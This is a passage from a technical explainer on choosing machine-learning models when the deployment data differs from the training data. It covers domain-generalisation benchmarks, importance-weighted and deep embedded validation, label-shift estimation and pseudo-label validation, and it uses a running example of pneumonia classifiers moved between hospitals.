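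Leave-one-domain-out fails here for a different reason. There are only two training domains, so each trial model trains on one, without a second domain for comparison. If the reversed domain is one of the two, a network that learns colour from either domain does very badly on the other, so a network that has learned nothing gets selected because it scores 50%. That is probably why invariant risk minimisation scored about 49% on both of the targets where this could happen.

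Invariant risk minimisation appears to make no difference on Colored MNIST under training-domain validation, but beats plain training by almost 12 points under oracle selection. The 70.2% accuracy under oracle selection shows only that some of the 20 settings worked. The gain also did not carry over to the other six datasets, where invariant risk minimisation averaged 69.0% under oracle selection, 1.8 points below plain training.

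A developer who looked at the two training domains separately would notice that the colour network's accuracy differs by ten points between them, while the shape network's doesn't. Choosing the more stable network would be right here, but it also assumes that whatever varies among the training domains will vary further in the target.

### Pooled validation or whole domains

The DomainBed results seem to favour training-domain validation over leave-one-domain-out, by 67.0% to 63.8% for plain training. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) argues for leave-one-domain-out. It assumes that the domains are independent draws from a distribution over domains, and bounds the average error on a new domain by the training error plus terms for the complexity of the model class and for sampling error. With $n$ domains and $m$ examples from each, some of those terms shrink as $mn$ grows, but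 others shrink only as $n$ grows. A developer with X-rays from three hospitals therefore can't make up for the lack of a fourth by collecting more from the same three. Accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains is too optimistic because it omits the error from sampling a limited number of domains, which accuracy on a held-out domain includes.

To test this, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers, mostly on features from a fixed pretrained network. A single number sets the strength of regularisation (the pressure to keep a model simple) in these classifiers, so they could search its whole range densely. Holding out whole domains gave higher accuracy in 8 of 11 comparisons and was at most 0.2 points worse in the other three. The largest gain was on photographs from wildlife cameras, 45.4% against 38.8%. Holding out whole domains also generally led to stronger regularisation,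 as their theory predicts. They attribute the contrary result in DomainBed to its search, which they say tried too few random settings (20) to tune a deep network reliably.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Without Colored MNIST, the gap in DomainBed shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8, and Li and colleagues did not test on Colored MNIST. If the developers have several domains and can run a thorough search, holding out whole domains is the better-supported choice. With only two training domains, this method can fail badly because each trial model learns from a single domain.

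### Leaks through pretraining and preset ranges

Benchmarks like DomainBed are supposed to hide the target from everything except the oracle. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the target still gets in through the pretrained weights and the hyperparameter ranges.

For its photographic datasets, DomainBed starts from networks already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the target also consists of photographs of everyday objects, the network has already seen similar labelled data. Yu and colleagues compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects, training only the last layer was better, 67.9% against 65.5%. On sketches, which look little like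 ImageNet, it was far worse, 45.9% against 77.1%. When they started from weights pretrained without labels, training the whole network was better on Office-Home, 57.3% against 43.4%. High scores on photographic targets therefore partly reflect ImageNet's labels, not only what the network learned from the training domains.

The other leak is in the ranges from which DomainBed draws its random settings. A researcher who already knows which values work on the target can choose a range around them, and every later step will look legitimate. Yu and colleagues estimated the possible gain from the difference in performance between settings chosen with the oracle and settings chosen with the validation set. It was between 0.07 and 1.26 points in four experiments on two large datasets, and it fell by 35% to 79% when a single setting had to be used for three target domains. These gains are small compared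 with the differences on Colored MNIST, but the algorithms in DomainBed mostly differ by about a point on average, so a leak of that size could change their ranking.

Yu and colleagues then reran ten algorithms from weights pretrained without labels, with two target domains per model where the data allowed. RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most during training, rose from seventh place to second. Fishr, which is meant to make training behave similarly across domains, fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages the network's weights from different points in training, stayed first. Fifth and ninth place were 0.7 points apart, so some of the reshuffling may be noise. RSC's rise is less likely to be noise, because its score went from 0.6 points below plain training to 2.2 above it.

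Larger pretrained models make it still harder to tell what a benchmark measures. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied methods that fine-tune CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of pairs. They measured how closely the original CLIP matched each target image to the name of its true class. After fine-tuning on the training domains, accuracy was close to perfect on well-matched images and could be almost zero on badly matched ones. Recent methods were no better than older ones on the badly matched images, but some of them beat a model trained on the target domain itself on the well-matched images. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that including the target domains in the pretraining data substantially affects results.

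Pretraining that covers the target is an advantage for a user. But a method that did well on photographs may not do as well on images such as a hospital's X-rays, which the pretraining may hardly have covered. Users can't check this in advance with the match score, because computing it requires the true class of each image.

### When source accuracy ranks models correctly

Training-domain validation often works despite all this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On many benchmarks the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once they had rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function:

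$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T(f)) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S(f)) + b.$$

The rescaling stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 ImageNet models tested on a re-collected version of ImageNet, and 98.4% for 162 models that classify satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that *agreement* between two models often follows a line as well.

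If the slope $a$ is positive and there is little scatter, the candidate with the highest source accuracy also has the highest target accuracy. But its target accuracy may be much lower than its source accuracy, in which case developers who trust the source score will overestimate its target accuracy even though they have chosen the best candidate. This harm is separate from that of choosing the wrong model, where developers lose the difference between its target accuracy and that of the best candidate.

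Suppose the two hospitals' accuracies, after a probit transform, follow a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5. Classifier A's accuracy then falls from 92% to 81.7%, and B's from 90.8% to 79.6%. A is still the better choice, but a hospital that planned its staffing around one diagnostic error in twelve cases will see more than one in six.

A near-perfect line can also mislead when two models perform similarly. Miller and colleagues fitted lines to models ranging from very poor to excellent, and the lines explain most of that variation. A and B differ by less than 0.08 on the probit scale. If models typically scatter around the line by that much, the line is little help in predicting which of the two is better at the second hospital.

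### Equal on the source, different on the target

The clearest exception in the study was Camelyon17, where models detect tumour tissue in microscope images and the target is a hospital missing from the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

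This is an example of underspecification, a term that *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) takes from D'Amour and colleagues. A problem is underspecified when several models do equally well on the source by relying on different features, and neither the training objective nor source validation determines which of them the developers will get. Sometimes the models differ only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The paper cites a study in which BERT language models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, but varied widely on a test where common shortcuts give the wrong answer.

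When candidates tie on source accuracy, choosing the highest score means choosing by noise. If their source accuracies really are equal, more data from the source distribution will not separate them. The developers need other information, such as training domains with different tissue staining, or a reason to rule out colour as a cue.

*TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) scores a checkpoint using its internal representation of the source data. The method links each source example to its nearest neighbours of the same class and measures the shape of the resulting networks, for instance whether a class splits into separate fragments. The paper reports evidence that the score helps identify robust checkpoints on several image, language and graph benchmarks. The score may well detect general fragility, but it uses no target data, so it gives the same ranking for every target, even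 when different models are best on different targets.

### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

Source accuracy can't separate models that tie on it, and when it is inversely related to target accuracy, choosing by it favours worse models. Teney and colleagues found inverse relations on Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. On Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks for between one and ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds. Within almost every network, the extra passes that slightly raised source accuracy also lowered target accuracy. They then trained multiple copies of the last layer with an added term that pushes the copies to rely on different features. These copies covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the pattern more clearly. In some of the networks, target accuracy first rose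 with source accuracy and then fell.

As with Colored MNIST, the explanation is a spurious correlation. The more a model relies on it, the better it does on the source and the worse on the target. Teney and colleagues call this misspecification, because the model that best meets the training objective is not the best one for the target. They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. In their ordering, which they describe as informal, small shifts give a rising line, larger ones give ties, no clear trend or a falling line, and with extreme shifts no model does well on the target.

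They also explain why earlier studies missed the falling lines. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse relation disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar source accuracy. Many researchers do something similar when they tune every model for source accuracy before comparing them. In one benchmark, all the methods scored 98% to 99% on the source, and its creators reported no correlation with target accuracy, but they were unlikely to find one in so narrow a range. Researchers who discard every model with less than the best source accuracy can't see whether any of those models did better on the target.

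This criticism is convincing, but it doesn't show that inverse relations are common, and Teney and colleagues say that the frequency of these relations is hard to estimate. On Camelyon17, ordinarily trained models differed little in source accuracy, and the most striking pattern came from models trained to be different from one another. The effect on early stopping matters more in practice. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and research-paper data that shifts over time, the checkpoint with the best source accuracy often didn't have the best target accuracy.

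Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many nuisance features (features unrelated to the true label), can reverse the relation between source and target accuracy. A network that fits every training label must use nuisance features to memorise the wrong ones. This lowers source accuracy only slightly, because those features behave in the source as they did in training. If they change in the target, the network's predictions change too.

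Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST until they fitted every label. Source and target accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but with more noise one rose as the other fell. They found the same pattern in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, using a version of the data where region and label were spuriously correlated. The relation was inverse when the label-noise rate was 0.5 and the networks fitted every label. It was positive without the noise, and weaker but still positive when networks trained with the noise stopped short of fitting every label. A rate of 0.5 is far higher than most datasets would have, so these experiments are better evidence that the effect can occur than of how large it usually is.

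They also prove a result for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses $k$ nuisance features, with weights whose sizes lie between $\tau$ and $M$. If the shift tends to push against those weights, the classifier misclassifies a shifted point that it had placed in the positive class with probability at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how directly the average shift opposes the weights, $\sigma$ is the random spread of the shift, and $C$ is the highest score the classifier gives to any point before the shift. The theorem requires $C$ to be at most $\tau\gamma k$. Each extra nuisance feature adds a small push in the wrong direction, so $\Gamma$ grows roughly in proportion to $k$ once $k$ is large.

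More data may therefore not help. At a fixed rate of label noise, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise, and in the simulations the classifier used more nuisance features as the data grew. Source accuracy kept rising while target accuracy fell. Developers who suspect noisy labels, as with X-rays labelled by software, have a reason to stop training before the network fits every label, even if the validation score is still improving.

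### Tuning as the shift grows

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) directly measures whether gains from tuning on source data carry over to target data. It covers seven engineering datasets and 12 methods, each of which predicts a number and an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The benchmark tunes every method on source data only, then tests it under no shift, soft shift and hard shift. Under soft shift, the target mostly overlaps the source but has different proportions. Under hard shift, the target has little or no counterpart in the source, as with concrete older than any in the training data, days hotter than any on record, or a jet engine developing a new kind of fault.

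They judged the intervals by a score that penalises width and adds a heavy penalty when the true value falls outside the interval. For each of the 280 combinations of tuned method, dataset and random seed, they compared the improvement on source validation data with the improvement on test data.

| Level of shift | Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | Share of cases where tuning beat the default settings |
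|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard | 0.04 | 49% |

Under soft shift, tuning helped about as often as with no shift. Under hard shift, it was about as likely to hurt as to help, and some of the losses were large. One method used a Gaussian process, which predicts from nearby training examples and gives wider intervals farther from them. The settings to tune included its kernel, the function that determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. On data from ships at higher speeds than in training, choosing the kernel by source validation cut the share of true values inside the intervals from 100% to 54%. On buildings with more glass than any in training, choosing it the same way raised the share from 25% to 72%, and nothing in the source data would have distinguished the two cases.

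Those swings came from choosing the wrong settings, whereas the harm from false confidence was more uniform. Without shift, the four methods that calibrate their intervals on held-out source data covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an answer, and Lawal and colleagues detected no systematic difference in how the methods ranked. Even if an engineer had picked the best of the 11, its intervals would have missed far more often than they were supposed to. The twelfth method could decline to answer, and did so on 85% of hard-shift examples on average.

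One of the datasets comes from a pollution sensor on an Italian street. Methods trained on data from before December covered 93% to 97% of held-out readings from the same months. From December to March, a Gaussian process covered only 69% to 74%. Its validation results from before December did not indicate the drop.

The 280 cases are far from independent because they come from only seven datasets and five random seeds, and the models are small by current standards. The correlation of 0.04 is therefore better evidence that source tuning is unreliable under severe shift than that it never helps. Importance-weighted validation does not solve this problem when the source has no examples like the target's.

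The way developers split the labelled data also matters, even before any shift occurs. The jet-engine data contain many readings from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues chose calibration readings at random, the same engines appeared in both the training and calibration data, and coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 points lower than when they kept each engine's readings in only one of the two sets. The intervals were also narrower, which made them look more precise. Splitting X-rays by image instead of by patient can cause the same error.

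Lawal and colleagues recommend testing along the variable that will change in use, for instance by training on the cooler days and testing on the hottest ones available. Developers with data from four hospitals could similarly hold out the one that differs most from the rest and report the model's accuracy there separately from the pooled score. That would give them a more realistic estimate of accuracy at a fifth hospital, if it differs from the others in roughly the same way as the held-out one.

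## Reusing source labels to estimate target error

Developers who choose a model by source accuracy ignore the 1,000 X-rays the second hospital supplied. These have no diagnoses, but they show what kinds of patients the hospital treats. The first hospital has diagnoses for many patients of the same kinds, so the developers can adjust its validation set to resemble the second hospital's patients.

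### Importance weighting

Importance-weighted validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007, gives each labelled source example a weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},$$

which says how much more common inputs like $x$ are in the target than in the source. Under covariate shift, the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,|\,x]$ at a given input is the same in both domains. (The loss $\ell$ might be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.) Multiplying and dividing by $p_S(x)$ gives

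$$R_T(f)=\int p_T(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\,|\,x]\,dx=\int p_S(x)\,w(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\,|\,x]\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The last expression is an average over the source, where labels are available, so we can estimate it from $n$ held-out source examples as $\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. This estimate is unbiased if the weights are exact. The covariate shift assumption makes the target error identifiable, and weighting is one way to compute it.

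Suppose patients over 65 make up 20% of the first hospital's patients and 70% of the second's. Each older patient in the validation set gets a weight of $0.7/0.2=3.5$, and each younger one gets $0.3/0.8=0.375$.

| Classifier | Error, 65 and under | Error, over 65 | Source error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 8.0% | 15.5% |
| B | 9% | 10% | 9.2% | 9.7% |

Model A is better at the first hospital because it does well on younger patients, who are the majority there. Most patients at the second hospital are older, so weighting reverses the choice.

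The weighted estimates add up to 25.2%, which is consistent with the minimum of 20% that the classifiers' disagreements imply. If the estimates are right, B is correct on about 129 of the 200 disagreements and A on about 71.

The calculation assumes that A is wrong on 20% of older patients at both hospitals. If A relies on the metal token and the second hospital uses tokens differently, A's error within each age group will change, and weighting by age can't correct for that.

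Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

In the example, the effective sample size is $n/(0.8\times0.375^2+0.2\times3.5^2)=n/2.56$, or about 39% of the nominal sample size. A validation set of 1,000 images is equivalent to about 390 because the result depends mostly on the 200 older patients. The standard error of A's estimated error rises from 0.9 points to 2.2. The estimated gap between A and B is 5.8 points with a standard error of at most 2.7, so the preference for B is probably not due to noise. If the gap were 1.2 points, as in the source, 1,000 images would be too few to tell which model is better.

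### Estimating the weights

Developers rarely know either density, and densities of images are very hard to estimate. They only need the ratio, though, and a classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs supplies it. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* derives the formula from Bayes' rule. If the developers train the classifier on $n_S$ source inputs and $n_T$ target inputs, then

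$$w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\,|\,x)}{P(\text{source}\,|\,x)}.$$

For example, a pool of 1,000 X-rays from each hospital contains 900 older patients, 700 of them from the second hospital. A classifier that uses only age should therefore give an older patient a 77.8% chance of coming from the second hospital. The odds are 3.5 to 1, so the weight is 3.5, which is correct. Training this classifier requires no diagnoses.

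There are other ways to estimate the ratio. The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure chooses weights that bring the reweighted source distribution as close as possible to the target distribution. Kernel mean matching chooses weights so that the averages of many features match between both distributions.

The choice of inputs matters more than the choice of method. A classifier that sees the whole X-ray can learn to identify the hospital almost perfectly, as Zech and colleagues' network did. It will then give nearly every source image a weight close to zero, and the few images it classifies with less certainty will dominate the estimate. Many of the cues it uses, such as the look of the scanner's output, may be unrelated to either classifier's errors. But if the developers leave out a feature that does affect the errors and differs between the hospitals, the estimate will be wrong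 even though the weights are stable.

### Groups that the source lacks

The derivation divides by $p_S(x)$, so every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source (overlapping support). Suppose the first hospital treats nobody over 65. Each of its patients then gets a weight of $0.3/1=0.3$, and the weighted error is 1.5% for A and 2.7% for B. Many implementations rescale the weights to average 1, which gives 5% and 9%. Both versions favour A, but if the error rates on older patients are still 20% and 10%, the true target error is 15.5% for A and 9.7% for B.

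The source's incomplete coverage can be detected from the weights but not from the estimates. Correct weights average 1 over the source, but these average 0.3, the share of target patients that the source covers. Rescaling them to average 1 hides the problem. Without the error rates on older patients, the developers can say only that A's target error is between 1.5% and 71.5%.

A group that is merely rare causes a different problem. If older patients are 1% of the source, each has a weight of 70. A validation set of 1,000 images contains about ten from older patients, and one extra mistake on these raises the estimated error by 7 points. The effective sample size is about 20. The estimate is still unbiased, but a developer who compares dozens of candidates this way will probably pick one that was lucky on those ten images.

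### Deep embedded validation

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a 2019 conference paper, proposes reducing this noise by computing the weights from a network's internal features instead of from the input. If adaptation has aligned the source and target features, the ratio of feature densities stays closer to 1 than the ratio of input densities, so the effective sample size is larger.

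The method, called deep embedded validation, evaluates each candidate separately. It computes the candidate's features for the source training data, the target data and a held-out source validation set. It then trains a small classifier to tell source features from target features, converts the classifier's probabilities into weights, and computes the candidate's weighted loss on the validation set.

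The second part of the method is a control variate, a correction that exploits a quantity whose true average is known. Correct weights average 1, so if the weights in a particular validation set average more than that, inputs typical of the target are over-represented by chance. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\eta\Big(\frac1n\sum_i w_i-1\Big),\qquad \eta=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,\,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

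Suppose the first hospital's validation set contains 22% older patients instead of 20%. The weights then average 1.0625, and if the error rates within each group are as expected, A's weighted error is 16.9% instead of 15.5%. For A, $\eta$ is −0.218, so the correction subtracts $0.218\times0.0625$, or 1.4 points, bringing the estimate back to 15.5%. Over many validation sets, the correction would reduce the standard error of A's estimate from 2.2 points to 2.0.

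The paper used several rules to choose settings for one adaptation algorithm on the VisDA challenge data and for another on Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

| Selection rule | VisDA | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 66.4 | 82.6 |
| Importance weighting with features from a pretrained network | 54.7 | 83.7 |
| Deep embedded validation without the control variate | 70.2 | not reported |
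| Deep embedded validation | 72.4 | 87.8 |
| Oracle | 72.6 | 88.2 |

Part of this gain may come from avoiding obviously bad learning rates, since the candidates included rates from 0.0001 to 0.01. The settings published by the algorithms' designers also scored 71.9% on VisDA and 87.5% on Office-31.

The paper describes the estimate as unbiased, but this requires covariate shift in the features, meaning that inputs with the same features have the same label probabilities in both domains. Covariate shift in the original inputs doesn't guarantee this, because a network can discard the information that distinguishes two inputs with different labels. In the extreme case above, where adaptation matches each hospital's sick patients with the other's healthy ones, all the weights are 1 and the weighted error is zero. Deep embedded validation would rank that classifier first, although it is wrong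 about every target patient.

Deep embedded validation also gives each candidate its own weights, so one candidate can beat another just because the classifiers used to estimate their weights made different mistakes. When all candidates share one set of weights, an error in the weights affects them all and may partly cancel in the comparison.

### A test on simulated physics

*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of weighting on neural networks that imitate engineering simulations of four tasks: hot rolling of steel slabs, sheet metal forming, electric motor design and heatsink design. The networks learned from simulations in one range of settings, such as slab thickness, and had to predict results in another range, for which they had the settings but no results. The researchers trained 1,508 networks with four adaptation algorithms, varying how strongly each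 aligned the two domains.

Covariate shift is a safe assumption here because the settings fully determine the simulation's result. But the source and target ranges don't overlap, so the support condition fails. Any useful weights therefore have to come from an imperfect estimate of the density ratio.

The table shows target errors on hot rolling, averaged over the four adaptation algorithms. The errors are root mean squared errors on normalised outputs, so lower is better.

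| Network | No adaptation | Source error | Importance weighting | Deep embedded validation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 0.23 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 0.20 |
| Transolver | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.66 |

The oracle column shows that adaptation produced better networks in every case. Importance weighting beat selection by source error in 7 of the 12 combinations of network and algorithm, and on average its choices were about as good as not adapting. Deep embedded validation chose networks worse than the unadapted one in 10 of the 12. For PointNet with DANN, an algorithm that trains the features to fool a domain classifier, it picked networks with an average error of 1.448, compared with 0.237 for importance weighting and 0.224 for the oracle. Results varied a lot between random seeds, so a few very bad choices account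 for some of the high averages.

The task was so hard because the networks had low source errors even when their target errors were high. The PointNet networks that the various rules selected had average source errors between 0.029 and 0.032, while their target errors ranged from 0.22 to 1.58. Weighting only changes how much each source example's error counts, so if a network makes almost no errors on source examples, no sensible set of weights will reveal that it fails on target data.

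Hot rolling had a severe shift, and the weighting methods did better on some of the other tasks. Setinek and colleagues list the best pair of adaptation algorithm and selection rule for each of 13 combinations of task and network. The best pair used source error in six combinations, importance weighting in four and deep embedded validation in three. They conclude that no algorithm or rule was consistently best, and that selection arguably mattered as much as adaptation. Since they needed target errors to identify the best pairs, an engineer can't use the list to choose a rule for a new task.

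### Weighting by class

Under label shift, the weights $w(y)=p_T(y)/p_S(y)$ depend on the label instead of the input. The developers know $p_S(y)$ from the source labels but have to estimate $p_T(y)$. A standard method, black-box shift estimation, estimates it from a classifier's predictions.

Suppose 30% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia, and that A misses 15% of the sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, which gives its usual error of 8%. At the second hospital, A flags 13% of the X-rays. Under label shift, A flags the same shares of sick and healthy patients there, so the share of sick patients $\pi$ satisfies

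$$0.85\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)=0.13,$$

which gives $\pi=10\%$. The weights are $0.1/0.3=0.33$ for sick patients and $0.9/0.7=1.29$ for healthy ones, and A's estimated target error is $0.1\times15\%+0.9\times5\%=6\%$.

With more than two classes, the same idea gives a system of linear equations, $Cw=\mu$, for the weights $w$. Here $C_{ij}$ is the probability in the source that the classifier predicts class $i$ and the true class is $j$, and $\mu_i$ is the share of target inputs for which it predicts $i$. $C$ must be invertible, and every target class must occur in the source. A weak classifier makes the solution unstable. If A flagged 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged at the second hospital would change the estimated share of sick patients by ten points.

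Disagreements between classifiers can expose a wrong assumption. Suppose B misses 26% of sick patients and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. The label-shift estimate of its target error is then 4.4%, and the estimates for A and B total 10.4%, well below the 20% minimum. Label shift therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the developers should not trust either estimate.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) allows the label and a few features to change together, as long as the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those few, stays the same. For instance, customers might leave a company more often than before in some states and less often in others, while those who leave in each state look the same as before. The weights then depend on both the label and the shifted features.

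The method searches for weights that make the reweighted source inputs match the target inputs, while using as few features as possible. The solution is unique if the unshifted features differ enough between the possible combinations of label and shifted features. On real datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. It still relies on the assumption that only a few features have shifted.

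### When the source labels are a biased sample

So far, every source patient has had a diagnosis. In practice, a hospital may only have a reliable label for patients whose doctors ordered a particular test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this problem with covariate shift. Let $D$ be 1 if a source patient's label is known and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_S(x)$ be the probability that it is known for a patient with features $x$. Then

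$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,\frac{D}{\pi_S(x)}\Big].$$

If the first hospital tests half of its older patients and a quarter of its younger ones, each labelled older patient has a weight of $3.5/0.5=7$ and each labelled younger patient has a weight of $0.375/0.25=1.5$.

The formula assumes that covariate shift holds, that the density ratio is bounded, that every kind of source patient has some chance of getting a label, and that, among patients with the same recorded features, the decision to test is unrelated to the outcome.

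Because these double weights are noisy, Ulichney and Coston use them only as a correction. They train a model $\hat\mu(x)$ on labelled source patients to predict the classifier's loss from a patient's features, and average its predictions over the target patients. They then add a weighted average of $\hat\mu$'s errors on labelled source patients. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in $\hat\mu$ and the errors in the weights, so it is small if either is accurate.

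They tested the estimator on intensive-care records from several US hospitals, using real patient features but simulating outcomes and testing decisions so that they knew the true target error. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the source's. Its advantage was smaller in root mean squared error, which also counts noise. Correcting for covariate shift alone did about as well at one hospital, correcting for selective testing alone did about as well at another, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

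With real laboratory results, the methods sometimes gave quite different estimates, and nobody can tell which was right because the untested patients have no labels. In further simulations, every estimator became biased when an unrecorded variable affected both testing and the outcome. This is a realistic concern because doctors often order a test when a patient looks ill in a way the record doesn't capture.

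### Training a second model

A second model trained on source labels can also help judge the candidates. In *Mixed Samples as Probes for Unsupervised Model Selection in Domain Adaptation*, Hu, Liang and colleagues describe training extra models on source data as the traditional approach to model selection without target labels.

In reverse validation, a candidate model first predicts labels for the target inputs. The developers then train a second model with the same algorithm, using the target inputs and these pseudo-labels as the labelled data and the source inputs as the unlabelled data. They measure the second model's error against held-out source labels. If the candidate's pseudo-labels are mostly wrong, with no consistent pattern, the second model has little to learn from and will do badly on the source.

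This test can miss consistent mistakes. For example, a candidate might call every sick target patient healthy and every healthy one sick because the adaptation algorithm matched the wrong groups. If the algorithm makes the same mismatch when adapting back to the source, the second model swaps the classes again and predicts the source labels perfectly. A good candidate can also fail the test. If the second hospital has few young patients, the second model may do badly on the first hospital's young patients even though the candidate's pseudo-labels were right. The method also takes a lot of compute because it trains another model for every candidate.

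Pseudo-label validation needs only one extra model, an imputation model that predicts labels for the target inputs. Developers split the labelled source data in half at random, then train the candidate models on one half and the imputation model on the other. They use the imputation model to label every target input and choose the candidate with the lowest loss on these pseudo-labels. *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wang, 2023) develops the approach for kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves with a penalty that controls how smooth they are. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (Weill and Wang, 2026) extends it to classification and counts.

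Wang illustrates the need for this by fitting a curve on the interval from 0 to 1. Five-sixths of the source points lie in the left half, and five-sixths of the target points lie in the right half. Of three penalties, the medium one had the lowest excess error on the source, 0.013 against 0.021 for the small one. On the target, the small penalty had the lower error, 0.017 against 0.024, because the medium one oversmoothed the curve where source data were sparse. Ordinary validation on source data would therefore choose the wrong penalty for the target.

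It may seem odd to judge candidates by the labels of another imperfect model, but some imperfections matter much more than others. Let $f^*(x)$ be the true average label at $x$, and write the pseudo-label as $\tilde y=f^*(x)+b(x)+\varepsilon$, where $b$ is the imputation model's systematic error, or bias, and $\varepsilon$ is random error from its training sample. For two candidates $f_1$ and $f_2$ and squared-error loss,

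$$(f_1-\tilde y)^2-(f_2-\tilde y)^2=(f_1-f^*)^2-(f_2-f^*)^2-2(f_1-f_2)(b+\varepsilon).$$

The first two terms on the right give the comparison the developers want, and the last is the error that the pseudo-labels add. The part with $\varepsilon$ tends to average out over many target inputs, as long as the random errors aren't strongly correlated across inputs, but the part with $b$ remains if the bias consistently favours one candidate.

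Weill and Wang make this precise with an oracle inequality, which compares the selected candidate with the best one available. For squared-error loss, with $m$ candidates and $n$ target inputs, it has the form

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f)\le(1+\epsilon)\,\mathcal{E}(f_{\text{best}})+C\Big(1+\frac1\epsilon\Big)\left(\overline{b^2}+\frac{\sigma^2\log^2(m/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the excess error on the target inputs, $\overline{b^2}$ bounds the average squared bias, $\sigma$ measures the random error and $C$ is a constant. For any $\epsilon > 0$, the inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The variance is divided by $n$, but the bias is not. Other losses add a small term.

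Weill and Wang recommend training the imputation model with very little smoothing, even though this makes it too erratic to use as the final model. In one simulation where they varied only the imputation model's penalty, the selected candidate had an excess error of 0.011 with a penalty of 0.00001 and 0.114 with a penalty of 0.001. They also recommend using predicted probabilities as pseudo-labels, since rounding them to 0 or 1 introduces bias.

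*Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (ICML 2026) likewise proves that bias determines selection quality. Its method works with any adaptation algorithm and doesn't need density ratios.

Avoiding density ratios can be an advantage. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every target input is exactly 0.5. The density ratio is infinite, but if the true curve is smooth, source points near 0.5 are still informative. Weill and Wang measure the value of the source labels by a different effective sample size that depends on this smoothness instead of on weights. In this case, $n$ source labels are worth roughly $\sqrt n$ target labels, so 10,000 source labels would be worth about 100 target labels.

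The guarantees still require covariate shift, target inputs within the range of the source inputs, and a model class that can represent the true curve. If the token predicts pneumonia at the first hospital but not at the second, an imputation model trained at the first may rely on it too. A would then score too well against the pseudo-labels because they contain the same mistakes.

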